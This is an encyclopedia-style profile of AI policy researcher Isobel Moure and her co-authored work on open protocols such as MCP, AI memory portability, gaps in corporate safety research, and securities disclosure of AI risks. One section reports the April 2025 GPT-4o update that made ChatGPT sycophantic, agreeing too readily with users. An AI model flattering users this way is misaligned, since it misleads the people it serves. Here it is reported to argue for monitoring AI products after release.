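# Isobel Moure: Education, Work at the AI Disclosures Project and Publications

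## Education and appointment at the Social Science Research Council

Isobel Moure is a researcher who writes about competition between AI companies and what they should disclose to outsiders. She is known for her work at the AI Disclosures Project, a programme of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a nonprofit research organisation in New York. The SSRC mentions one publication in her staff biography, an article on open protocols, the shared technical rules that let systems from different companies work together. She has co-written nearly all her published work, most of it with the project's two directors, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss.

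Moure has a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and computer science from Barnard College, a women's college affiliated with Columbia University, according to her SSRC staff page, *Isobel Moure*. She also worked as a research assistant to Robert Remez, according to her author note in the online publication AI Frontiers, also titled *Isobel Moure*. Remez is a professor of psychology who studies how listeners follow speech amid other sounds and what makes one talker sound different from another, according to his Barnard faculty profile, *Robert Remez*.

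Neither biography of Moure gives dates for the degree or the assistantship. Strauss called her a "recent graduate" in August 2025, so she probably finished her studies shortly before joining the project. There appears to be no public account of why she turned from speech perception to the economics and policy of AI.

### The AI Disclosures Project

The SSRC announced the project, led by O'Reilly and Strauss, on 18 July 2024. Its purpose was to develop best practices for what firms disclose about their AI models, so that stakeholders could get consistent and accurate information about how companies build and use them. The project's concept of disclosure starts from the ordinary business meaning of information that a company makes available to people outside it.

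The SSRC launched the project because it thought most AI governance frameworks of the time overlooked companies' own commercial behaviour. Those frameworks dealt with what models can do, how bad actors might misuse them, and how to secure high-risk fields. But a firm may also rush a product out to gain scale while the market is young, then exploit its position once the market matures, or it may find a risk and spend too little on fixing it. Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), a news report from the day after the announcement, sets out this reasoning and O'Reilly's complaint about disclosure. He said that companies' information about AI turned up in research papers, on earnings calls or through whistleblowers, and that nobody could compare it from one year to the next.

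He modelled his proposed improvement on accounting. Companies in the United States prepare their accounts under a common set of rules, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, so investors can compare one firm's figures with another's. The project proposed to work towards "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", supported by a systematic framework for disclosure and auditing. It planned to base these on the practices of companies that already behaved responsibly instead of imposing them from above. That probably makes a standard easier for business to accept, but it also means starting from whatever the willing companies already do.

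Both directors came to AI from the study of large internet platforms. O'Reilly founded O'Reilly Media, a technical book publisher and conference organiser, and helped popularise the terms "open source" (software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse) and "Web 2.0" (the generation of websites built on users' contributions). Strauss has a doctorate in economics from the New School for Social Research in New York, is a visiting associate professor at the University of Johannesburg, and has taught macroeconomics at New York University and Rice University. According to his SSRC staff page, *Ilan Strauss*, he has also consulted for United Nations bodies and shared a grant to investigate how the biggest technology companies acquire technological capabilities.

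O'Reilly and Strauss had already worked on the same research programme at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. O'Reilly oversaw it with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, and Strauss was its head of digital economy research. Its subject was what the SSRC, on the project's people page, calls "algorithmic rents". In economics, a rent is income that a firm earns from controlling something others need, beyond what it could charge under competition. On a platform, the scarce thing is often users' attention, which an algorithm allocates by deciding which product or post appears first. A platform that is hard to leave can adjust that ranking in its own favour, for instance by giving the best places to sellers who pay for them, and so take a larger share of what sellers earn.

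O'Reilly (2026) was still concerned with this problem in *The Architecture of Participation*, which describes small businesses on Amazon and developers in the app stores. They are free to take part, but they do not control the terms, and much of the value they create goes to the company that runs the platform. The AI Disclosures Project applied the same concern to the AI market, whose structure was not yet fixed.

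The AI Disclosures Project's new website, in use by June 2026, lists three funders: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation for 2024 and 2025, and the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation from 2024 with no end date. The Omidyar Network had also sponsored the research on algorithmic rents, which involved some of the same people.

Sruly Rosenblat, the fourth member of the team Moure joined, has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Hunter College in New York. He works on membership inference attacks, which are statistical tests of whether a model was trained on a particular text. He led the technical side of the project's most widely reported early study, on OpenAI's use of copyrighted books that were not publicly available.

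By its first anniversary, the project had moved somewhat away from the accounting analogy. In *Year One*, a review for the project's newsletter dated 28 August 2025, Strauss described the mission as building "healthy AI markets", with open protocols and auditable telemetry at its centre. Moure's first publications date from this period and use these terms throughout.

A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that lets systems built by different companies communicate. For example, email can pass between rival providers because both follow the same rules. O'Reilly makes the same point about the early web, where anyone could add something without permission as long as they followed the common protocols.

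An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. A travel website, for example, might use an airline's API to look up free seats. Businesses can also use an API to build products on an AI company's model, and their customers can use those products without opening the company's own chatbot. Whoever runs an API can decide who uses it and on what terms, so APIs vary in how open they are.

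Telemetry is the data a running system records about its operation. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, use the word for logs, traces and business metrics. A log records single events, such as an error or a user's request. A trace follows one request through all the steps the system takes to answer it, and a metric is a measurement such as the number of users or the cost of a reply. Companies already collect these records to keep their products working. Strauss and colleagues propose that governments also use them as a basis for confidential third-party audits.

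This stretches the idea of disclosure considerably, so that it covers both a company's report to investors and a stream of structured data that one system passes to another, or to an auditor, while the product is in use. The wider meaning appeals to people who distrust voluntary reports, since automatic records are harder to polish. But such records can contain users' private conversations and may, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, expose the companies to legal liability.

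### Her role and publications

O'Reilly and Strauss hired two researchers, Moure and Rosenblat, in the project's first year. Strauss's review does not give their start dates, but a working paper from April 2025 lists the project as Moure's affiliation, so she was appointed within nine months of the launch.

The review is the fullest public description of her work there. She coordinated the weekly roundup for *Asimov's Addendum*, the project's newsletter about AI companies' disclosures, the risks of AI in commercial use, and protocols. The newsletter had more than 1,000 subscribers by August 2025. She also attended the AI for Good summit in Geneva, an annual United Nations conference on uses of AI, and took part in several discussions, though their subjects are not given in the review. Her colleagues went to other events that year, Strauss to the AI summit in Paris and O'Reilly to a National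 Bureau of Economic Research conference on the economics of AI.

Strauss writes that Moure "led the writing" of the protocols article and "contributed to" the project's review of the AI research literature. The distinction looks deliberate, and it agrees with her SSRC biography, which says that she published on protocols and "supported" research into harms that appear after an AI product reaches the market. Strauss's account comes from an employer's first-anniversary newsletter, which is bound to be generous and calls both new researchers "superb".

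Her publications include:

- **April 2025:** *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, the literature review, an SSRC working paper by Strauss and colleagues on which she is the second of four authors.
- **30 July 2025:** *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, in AI Frontiers.
- **By August 2025:** a joint study of how AI systems credit the web pages they use, then under review at the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems*.
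- **2026:** a peer-reviewed version of the literature review by Strauss and colleagues, in volume 14 of the journal *IEEE Access*, with the same four authors in the same order.

She is also a co-author of a paper on AI and securities disclosure, the information that companies must give to investors.

### Titles and present post

Most sources call Moure a researcher, including the AI Frontiers author note and her SSRC staff page as it stood in July 2026. A second SSRC staff page, also titled *Isobel Moure*, had the heading "Technical LLM Researcher" in January 2026. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The text below still called her "a Researcher at the AI Disclosures Project" and listed the same degree and work as the other page, so the longer title is weak evidence of a change in duties. The SSRC's staff pages, Strauss's review and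 the author note give no support for calling her a "Program Associate".

It is less clear whether she still works at the project. A January 2026 copy of the project's people page on the SSRC website lists O'Reilly, Strauss and Rosenblat but not Moure, and a June 2026 copy of the project's new website presents the same three people as its team. O'Reilly's newsletter of 17 June 2026 is weaker evidence that she has left. It also identifies "the AI Disclosures team itself" as those three, but it is listing who attended a meeting of 20 experts that the project held at the Bellagio Center in Italy from 27 April to 1 May, so it would not have included a colleague who did not attend.

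The SSRC staff page of July 2026, however, describes her in the present tense as a researcher at the project. It is later than all three and comes from the organisation that employed her. But staff pages can stay online unchanged after an appointment ends, and the newest work mentioned on this one is the protocols article of July 2025. The *IEEE Access* paper does not help date her employment either, because it is a journal version of research the team first released in April 2025.

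In the January copies of the SSRC website, a staff page described Moure as a member of the project, but the project page left her out. At least one of the pages was incomplete or out of date, and nothing on either shows which, so her absence from a page is weak evidence that she had left. The new website does not mention her either. This is better evidence that she had left the team by June 2026, because whoever built the site had to decide whom to include, but the site gives no departure date.

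Moure was a researcher at the AI Disclosures Project by April 2025 and was still one that August. Her current post is unconfirmed, as no later dated statement from her, the SSRC or a subsequent employer appears to be public.

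## The case for open protocols in AI markets

Moure's main publication, written with O'Reilly and Strauss, argues that a few companies could come to control the market for AI applications and proposes how to prevent it. The three expect companies to keep users mainly through the personal data their products accumulate, and less through the quality of the underlying model. They want that data to move between rival products under shared technical rules, backed by law where companies refuse to release it.

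Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss make the argument in two 2025 publications. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* is the shorter version, an article in AI Frontiers. *Protocols and Power*, a longer policy brief that the SSRC issued in August, gives more detail on law, memory and banking.

Moure's name comes first on both the article and the brief because the names are in alphabetical order, according to footnotes in the brief and in the newsletter's reprint of the article, the AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025). In the AI Disclosures Project's first-year review, Strauss credits her with leading the writing of the article, but that credit does not cover the additions to the brief. The brief's title page lists her as a "Program Associate".

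Some of the ideas predate Moure's involvement. O'Reilly had described protocols as a form of disclosure in a newsletter essay that the brief quotes at length, and he and Strauss had worked on platform rents in London. The acknowledgements in both versions list David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol the piece recommends, among those who read or commented on it.

### From models to context

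Moure and colleagues begin by arguing that AI models are becoming interchangeable. OpenAI took an early lead with ChatGPT and tried to turn it into a platform for other developers, first with plugins and then with a store for customised chatbots. They thought its models no longer stood out by mid-2025. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was competitive and free to use. The search service Perplexity and the code editor Cursor bought models from several suppliers and let their users choose among them. Cursor's annual recurring revenue grew from zero to more than $100 million in 18 months.

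The evidence from late 2026 supports this only in part. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that use of open models is rising and that their performance gaps with closed models are narrowing. The Initiative promotes open source, but there is little doubt about the overall trend. In December 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) were still some months behind the best closed ones. That lag probably matters little for routine work but a good deal for the hardest work.

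O'Reilly himself raised a different problem in an August 2026 essay. Drew Breunig, a developer, had pointed out to him that AI companies were building more of a product's behaviour into the model's parameters, where outsiders can neither see nor edit it. O'Reilly concluded that the model was turning from a component into "an appliance you rent". Breunig had begun using two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, because they followed instructions better inside his own software, not to save money. He would have had no reason to switch if models were fully interchangeable.

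The original article has a similar difficulty. Moure and colleagues describe how Anthropic temporarily cut off direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was about to buy. They treat this as a sign that AI companies may resist working with competitors. But losing Claude would hardly have hurt Windsurf if another model had served its customers equally well.

Competition then moves to context, the data an AI application uses about a user and a task. Moure and colleagues compare a model without context to a borrowed phone, which is powerful but has none of your contacts, messages or logins. They distinguish "micro-context", meaning who the user is and what that person wants now, from "macro-context", the surrounding files and live data that determine which answers are sensible.

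Users' conversations and uploads can improve an AI product's results, which attracts more users, who bring more data. Each user also has more to lose by leaving as their context accumulates, since a new assistant would start without it. According to Moure and colleagues, companies strengthen this by bundling AI with products people already use, as Google does with Gemini in its office software, and by making memory a selling point. ChatGPT's memory, for instance, could store that someone "has a child" and use the fact in later replies.

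The argument follows O'Reilly and Strauss's earlier work on platform rents. Moure and colleagues suggest that once users depend on an AI product, its owner could raise prices, reduce privacy, weaken safety measures or let the answers get worse.

The logic is plausible, but neither version measures how much accumulated context deters people from switching. Cursor is also an awkward example, because the article cites it as proof that a newcomer can beat "incumbents sitting on more user data". One possible explanation is that a programmer's most useful context is the code, which the programmer already has and can give to any editor. If so, access to context matters more than having accumulated it, which is roughly the premise the proposal depends on.

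### How the Model Context Protocol works

The paper's main example of a remedy is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and anyone can use it for free.

MCP connects a client with a server. The client belongs to the AI application, and the server represents a service such as a file store or a calendar. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the application more strictly as a "host" that can run several clients at once, but Moure and colleagues call the application itself the client.

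Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting. The client gets a list of tools from the file store's server. The model picks the search tool and supplies the search terms, and the client sends the request. The server passes it to the file store's API and returns the result. The application then adds the notes to the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer.

The economic case for open protocols is that they reduce the number of connections developers must build. If 20 AI applications each need a separate link to each of 50 services, developers must build 20 × 50 = 1,000 links. Under a common protocol, each application needs one client adapter and each service needs one server adapter, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. The saving matters most to newcomers, because a twenty-first application would need one adapter instead of 50 new links to match its rivals.

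This count covers connections but not permissions. Each service must still decide whether to trust each application and what to let it do, and Moure and colleagues concede in the article that this remains a many-to-many problem. The problem remained a year later, when the Model Context Protocol (2026) team wrote in the release notes for the July 2026 version that authorization takes up most of the time developers spend on integration.

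Developers have nevertheless adopted MCP quickly. Moure and colleagues counted well over 5,000 servers in mid-2025. That December the Model Context Protocol (2025) team reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits, which programmers use to build clients and servers. By July 2026 downloads had passed 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Downloads overstate the number of people using the kits because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but growth on this scale is hard to explain without wide use.

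Wide use of a protocol does not guarantee a competitive market. Moure and colleagues themselves point out that Google came to dominate email and browsers even though email and the web run on open protocols. They attribute this to better products and to the way Google's applications work together. They also acknowledge that MCP may be increasing the use of the big companies' chatbots by giving them more tools. In 2026, for example, a Microsoft vice-president credited MCP with increasing the number of integrations on the company's AI development platform from dozens to thousands.

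They reply that a protocol needs supporting measures, which is fair but means the article's title is too strong. An open protocol does give users a way to leave a service. A dissatisfied Gmail user can move to another provider and still write to everyone on Gmail.

Another weak point in mid-2025 was that MCP belonged to Anthropic, one of the AI companies it was meant to restrain. Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, on 9 December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new body. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers still control its technical direction.

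O'Reilly called this "at least a partial guarantee" of independence, and "partial" seems right. No single company can now take the protocol back. But the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top-tier members, and these are the kind of companies whose power Moure and colleagues want to limit.

### Opening the platforms' APIs

MCP can carry only the context that someone agrees to expose. Owners of older platforms can limit what their APIs release, and developers of AI applications can withhold what the applications have learned about a user.

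Moure and colleagues point to Reddit, Twitter and Meta, which had put APIs behind paywalls or shut them down. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, was limiting access to Slack for Glean, a company that searches across a firm's internal data, while launching a competing product. A platform can also keep its API open but hold back the most useful part. Meta personalised its own chatbot with people's Facebook and Instagram histories but gave outside developers no way to fetch the same profile, even when a user wanted them to have it.

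They propose a legal right of access, starting with the major AI model providers and the companies the European Union designates as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. These companies would have to give accredited developers free access to user data, with the user's consent. The right would cover what users provide (such as profiles and files), what the company observes (such as clicks and purchases), and any inferences that materially shape the service, including AI memory.

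Read access would let an application see a user's messages or calendar, while write access would let it take actions such as sending an email or booking a meeting. Moure and colleagues want both guaranteed eventually but would start with read access.

This proposal is in tension with their view of regulation. They write that software architecture shapes markets more decisively than policy does, and that laws added later are easy to evade. But the platforms with the most to lose will not open their APIs just because a protocol exists, so the plan depends on a regulator forcing them to.

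Since 2025, many services have welcomed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Such companies benefit when agents use their products more. The hard cases are platforms that compete with the applications seeking access. Salesforce joined the Agentic AI Foundation, but the listed powers of the foundation's board do not cover what members release through their own APIs.

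The July 2026 version of MCP may even make rationing easier. Each request now identifies the application sending it and carries a label naming the requested tool, which a service can use to meter traffic. These features are sensible for running a busy server, but they would also help a platform charge for its most valuable tools or treat a rival's assistant differently.

Security matters more when agents have write access, because a mistaken or hijacked agent can delete data or send messages in someone's name. In the brief, Moure and colleagues call for ways to link each action to the person behind the agent and to limit permissions to particular tasks and periods. MCP had a standard authorization method in 2025, but using it was optional.

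The 2026 version tightens the checks on who issued a credential and stops clients from reusing one elsewhere. It also gives servers a more practical way to pause and ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to get confirmation before an agent runs a query that would delete data. Such checks reduce the danger, but they cannot stop an agent from misjudging a task it has permission to perform.

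### The banking precedents

Moure and colleagues cite open banking, in which customers let other firms use their bank accounts, as evidence that companies can share sensitive data safely. They compare a European law, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), with a technical standard from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an American industry body.

| | PSD2 | FDX |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law that binds banks | Voluntary industry standard |
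| Who gets access | Licensed third parties | Developers whom the customer authorises |
| Reading account data | Compulsory, free and in real time | Common format, no legal duty to share |
| Making payments | Compulsory | Not included |

FDX has 114 million customer connections and covers 660 kinds of financial data, but it leaves out payments, so it is not a precedent for write access. Both market pressure and government support helped it grow. Financial start-ups had been collecting data by logging in to customers' accounts and copying what was on the screen, which gave banks a reason to prefer a controlled channel. Officials encouraged the change, and in January 2025 the US consumer finance regulator formally recognised FDX as a standard-setter. Moure and colleagues acknowledge the government's help in a footnote, and add that the United States may now be moving backwards on open banking.

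Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, objects that the firms standing between banks and customers create security risks and strain the banks' systems. Moure and colleagues expect technology platforms to make the same complaint. They answer that regulators can accredit the firms, cap the number of requests and settle in advance who is liable when something goes wrong.

This deals reasonably well with abuse. It is weaker on cost, because a platform that must serve every accredited developer for free still has to pay for the computers, and the brief does not discuss who should bear that expense. Dimon has an interest in keeping customers' data inside his bank, but the expense is real.

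The brief acknowledges another limit to the comparison. A bank transaction has a date, an amount and two parties, whereas AI context includes conversations, code and guesses about a person's preferences. Somebody would therefore first have to define the "core user context" that companies must share. The brief would base this definition on developers' needs as they emerge, and suggests small trials under the Digital Markets Act.

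### Moving an assistant's memory

The most original part of the brief concerns the information AI applications themselves gather about users. In August 2025, OpenAI did not let outside developers read a person's ChatGPT memories, even with that person's consent.

MCP could carry such memories, because an application can act as a server as well as a client. A user's assistant could then fetch data from other services and also answer requests for what it knows about the user. Moure and colleagues describe arrangements in which each application runs its own memory server, the user chooses a central "hub" that every application reads from and writes to, or a hybrid keeps sensitive memories on the user's device. With any of these, developers would need a common profile that defined the data fields, the permissions and the meaning of consent.

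They see incentives as the main obstacle, since AI companies had "every reason to hoard user context". If voluntary sharing fails, they suggest that regulators consider treating a compulsory in-house memory as illegal tying, which means requiring customers to take one product to get another.

They also argue that existing privacy law "clearly" covers AI memory. Their own brief makes this doubtful because of how the law treats an assistant's inferences, which may be the most valuable thing the assistant holds. A footnote explains that the European right to move data usually excludes inferences, and that California gives people a right to know about inferences, which is different from a right to transfer them.

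The market has moved faster than the brief anticipated, though in a different form. By late March 2026, Google was offering to import memories and chat histories from other AI applications into Gemini (Google, *Make the switch*, 2026). *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots now let people download their conversations, and that Google and Meta accept files from competitors.

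Claude can import a summary of what another chatbot has stored about a user. The user pastes a prompt supplied by Anthropic into the old chatbot, which writes out the summary, and the user then copies it into Claude's settings. According to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Adds Ability to Import Memory From Other AI Providers*, this takes under a minute.

Users no longer have to start again when they leave a chatbot, which weakens Moure and colleagues' argument about lock-in. They were right that a company has little reason to help its users leave, but they paid less attention to how much it gains from helping a competitor's users switch to it, which is what the new tools mostly do.

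These tools do much less than the proposal calls for. The user makes a single copy by hand, and later changes to one assistant's memory don't reach the other. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says an import may take up to a day, depending on the service the chats come from. A summary written by the old chatbot may also omit information. A live connection through MCP would avoid these problems, but Google's and Anthropic's imports use files and pasted text.

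Like the screen scraping that came before open banking, Claude's method gets data out without the other company's cooperation. In American banking, that practice led to negotiated access and then to a shared standard. AI companies might follow the same course, or they might train their chatbots to refuse the request.

Portable memory creates its own risk by giving more parties access to intimate information. Moure and colleagues would keep private conversations separate from advertising, so an assistant could suggest a restaurant because a user is vegetarian but could not use a therapy-like exchange to sell them something. Users could review, correct and delete what an assistant had learned, and it would not remember sensitive questions unless they chose to let it.

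These rules are reasonable, but they are harder to apply once memory moves between applications. If you delete a fact from one assistant, copies may survive in a hub and in every application that read it, and the brief does not explain how those copies would be deleted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, has built a tool to show that people can transfer chatbot data while protecting their privacy.

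### Later essays and outside responses

O'Reilly has since extended the argument from protocols to market design in an essay published on 23 March 2026, which the newsletter also carried as *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*. He recalls that the chatbot market had looked like a race to become the dominant platform, and that MCP made room for many winners. He thinks this change will last even if another protocol replaces MCP.

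But agents that can connect to any service still need a way to find services, judge their quality and pay for them. O'Reilly asks, for example, who decides whether ChatGPT shows a user Booking.com or Airbnb, and on what basis. MCP does not settle that, and a company that controls the choice could charge for it, much as Amazon charges sellers for prominent placement. This adds substantially to the 2025 argument, which dealt mainly with access to data.

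The essay also includes a warning from the writer Venkatesh Rao, who told O'Reilly that protocols spread slowly and then become almost impossible to dislodge, as email's protocol has since 1982. Early mistakes in MCP could therefore last a long time. O'Reilly and Strauss returned to memory in their introduction to Rodriguez's essay *The Salesforce of agents won't be Salesforce*, arguing that the boundaries of an agent's memory should be an open standard first and a product feature second.

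The March essay names Strauss and Rosenblat as O'Reilly's colleagues on the project, but not Moure. In August he credited her, writing that he, Strauss and Moure had argued in *Protocols and Power* that competition moves to context as models become commodities. He dated the piece to "earlier this year", but it came out the year before.

Outside responses have been friendly and mostly concern O'Reilly's essays. Al Roth, a Nobel laureate in economics whose work on market design O'Reilly cites, drew attention to the March essay in a blog post, *Tim O'Reilly on market design in the age of A.I* (2026). The education technologist Stephen Downes endorsed the August essay in *Why Open Source Matters for AI* (2026).

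*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild et al., 2026) is a closer parallel. It argues that the way agents communicate will determine how widely AI spreads economic opportunity. The paper comes from researchers outside the project and supports the general idea, but it does not test the brief's specific remedies. Detailed published criticism of the brief is hard to find, and the most pointed objection to its proposals, Dimon's complaint, was about banks.

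## What AI companies study and what they should disclose

Open protocols can move data between products, but outsiders learn little from them about how an AI product behaves once millions of people use it. Moure co-authored two papers on that problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts what AI companies publish about risk, and *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) proposes that American securities law should cover AI failures.

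Her contributions to the count and the securities paper are hard to isolate. Strauss credits her for the count but does not say which parts she did. She is the last of four authors on the securities paper, which draws on an earlier article that Strauss and O'Reilly published without her. The paper still lists her at the project in October 2025.

### Counting the research

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open research database, and the team added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

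Searching titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" cut the collection by about half. An OpenAI model then filtered out around two-thirds of the remaining papers, leaving 1,178 on safety and reliability. The model sorted these into eight categories, including privacy and alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

The team split the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. After this adjustment, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

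The main result comes from a separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The search found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) on subjects listed as high-risk. Each percentage in this table is the subject's count divided by the group's adjusted total.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
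| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The companies devoted about twice the share of their output to accuracy that the universities did. They devoted a smaller share to medicine, misinformation and finance, and about the same share to everything else. Strauss and colleagues emphasise the explanation that companies avoid research that could hurt their products. That does not easily explain why universities, which have no chatbot to sell, published just as small a share on flattery and persuasion.

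Strauss and colleagues think concern about catastrophic future risks drew researchers in both groups towards the model itself. They also offer another explanation, which is that outsiders lack data on how people use AI products. This lack of data is the more convincing explanation for the universities, and Strauss and colleagues' policy proposal addresses it.

The project's publicity overstated the result. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) says that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product's release. But the other 4% is the share of high-risk papers among all the companies' generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The companies had 255 safety papers after the adjustment, and if these included all 67 high-risk papers, the share would be 26%. The working paper also estimates that 15–35% of the research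 on testing and evaluation deals substantively with AI in use.

Keyword searches are a crude way to identify a paper's subject. The medical keywords cover hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search misses abstracts that mention only patients or diagnoses. The behavioural list includes "addictive" and "persuasive" but no word for companionship, which weakens the finding that no paper covered people forming relationships with chatbots. The search can also count papers it shouldn't, because any abstract containing "financial" qualifies, even if the research was done entirely in a laboratory.

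The team did not collect research from Meta's website, and it left out system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's tests and risks. It also acknowledges missing an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's citation total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. The working paper names different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, and it does not report checking the labels against human judgement.

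The 2026 journal version by Strauss and colleagues has the same totals and cut-off date. The AI Disclosures Project thanked Changbai Li of Oregon State University for finding an error in the first working paper, but did not say what the error was. No newer count with the same categories appears to be public, and the figures largely predate the spread of AI agents.

The broad finding probably holds despite these problems, since doubling the company count to allow for missed papers would still give less than 9%. But it covers only published research. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep research internal, so a company may have studied a risk closely without publishing the results.

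### Access to the records of AI in use

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and users complained that it agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The update had done well in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI had given those results more weight than expert testers' doubts. The company later acknowledged that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy".

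The AI Disclosures Project blamed commercial pressure for OpenAI's update. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in the project's post, thought the update was an honest technical mistake. In his view, OpenAI's culture favoured useful answers over "engagement farming", even if that meant earning less than it could from advertising. The project replied that competition for market share still explained why OpenAI had released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results.

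That reply largely drops the idea that OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot but keeps the idea that it hurried. The evidence doesn't settle even that, because a company can overlook a test without rushing. Monitoring after release would help either way, so the policy proposal doesn't depend on who was right.

For high-risk uses, Strauss and colleagues want companies to supply three streams of data through a secure API:

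- Event logs with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included.
- Traces of the system's inputs, outputs and safety interventions.
- Records of each model's version, training and known limitations.

With these, a researcher could have compared GPT-4o's answers before and after the update and linked the flattery to a particular version.

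Verified academics would get limited samples. Accredited auditors would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand records, as with a subpoena. Because the records might expose a company to lawsuits, Strauss and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for companies that share data and for researchers who investigate it.

They compare this to suspicious activity reports, which American banks must file when they detect possible crime. The law protects banks that file in good faith and penalises those that fail to file. It also forbids banks to reveal that a report exists, so the comparison fits access for regulators much better than access for academics, who need to publish.

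Strauss and colleagues also say companies could open their records with "minimal effort", since monitoring tools already use compatible formats. Protecting users' privacy would be harder, because random noise protects people well in a table of counts but much less in a full conversation, which someone studying manipulation would most want to read. The paper leaves open who would accredit the auditors.

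Two companies have since given outside evaluators access on different terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

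Giving evaluators an employee's access goes beyond what Strauss and colleagues proposed in one respect, because the evaluators can question staff and look into things that no one thought to log. But the companies chose the evaluators, and other researchers see only what those evaluators publish. Such access also doesn't necessarily include customers' conversations, which companies may keep from most of their own staff too.

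An evaluator inside Anthropic also cannot see what a hospital's own software does with Claude's answers. Strauss and colleagues had similarly criticised Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, because it covered people using the company's app but not businesses using its API.

The arrangements also depend on the companies' willingness to continue them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators on its own but would take its other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole industry did.

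### Materiality and the cybersecurity model

The securities paper focuses instead on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Companies listed on a stock exchange already have to tell investors about important risks. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to apply that duty explicitly to AI.

The central test for disclosure is materiality. Information is material if there is a strong chance that a reasonable investor would think it important when deciding whether to invest. The Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976. Under a later ruling, whether an event that may not happen is material depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. There is no fixed percentage threshold, and a small sum can be material because of its circumstances.

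Strauss and colleagues take their model from the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. A company must announce a material cyber incident within four business days on Form 8-K, which listed companies use for important news between regular reports. It must also describe its cyber risks and who oversees them in its annual report, Form 10-K. The SEC had prepared companies for the rule with staff guidance in 2011 and a formal statement in 2018.

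The AI version would start with similar guidance on which events count. The SEC would then add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K and a permanent AI section to Form 10-K. In the annual section, companies would explain where they use AI, how they test it, who is accountable, and which outside models or cloud providers they depend on. Machine-readable labels would make the answers easier to compare. The SEC would also keep prosecuting "AI-washing", or exaggerating what a company does with AI.

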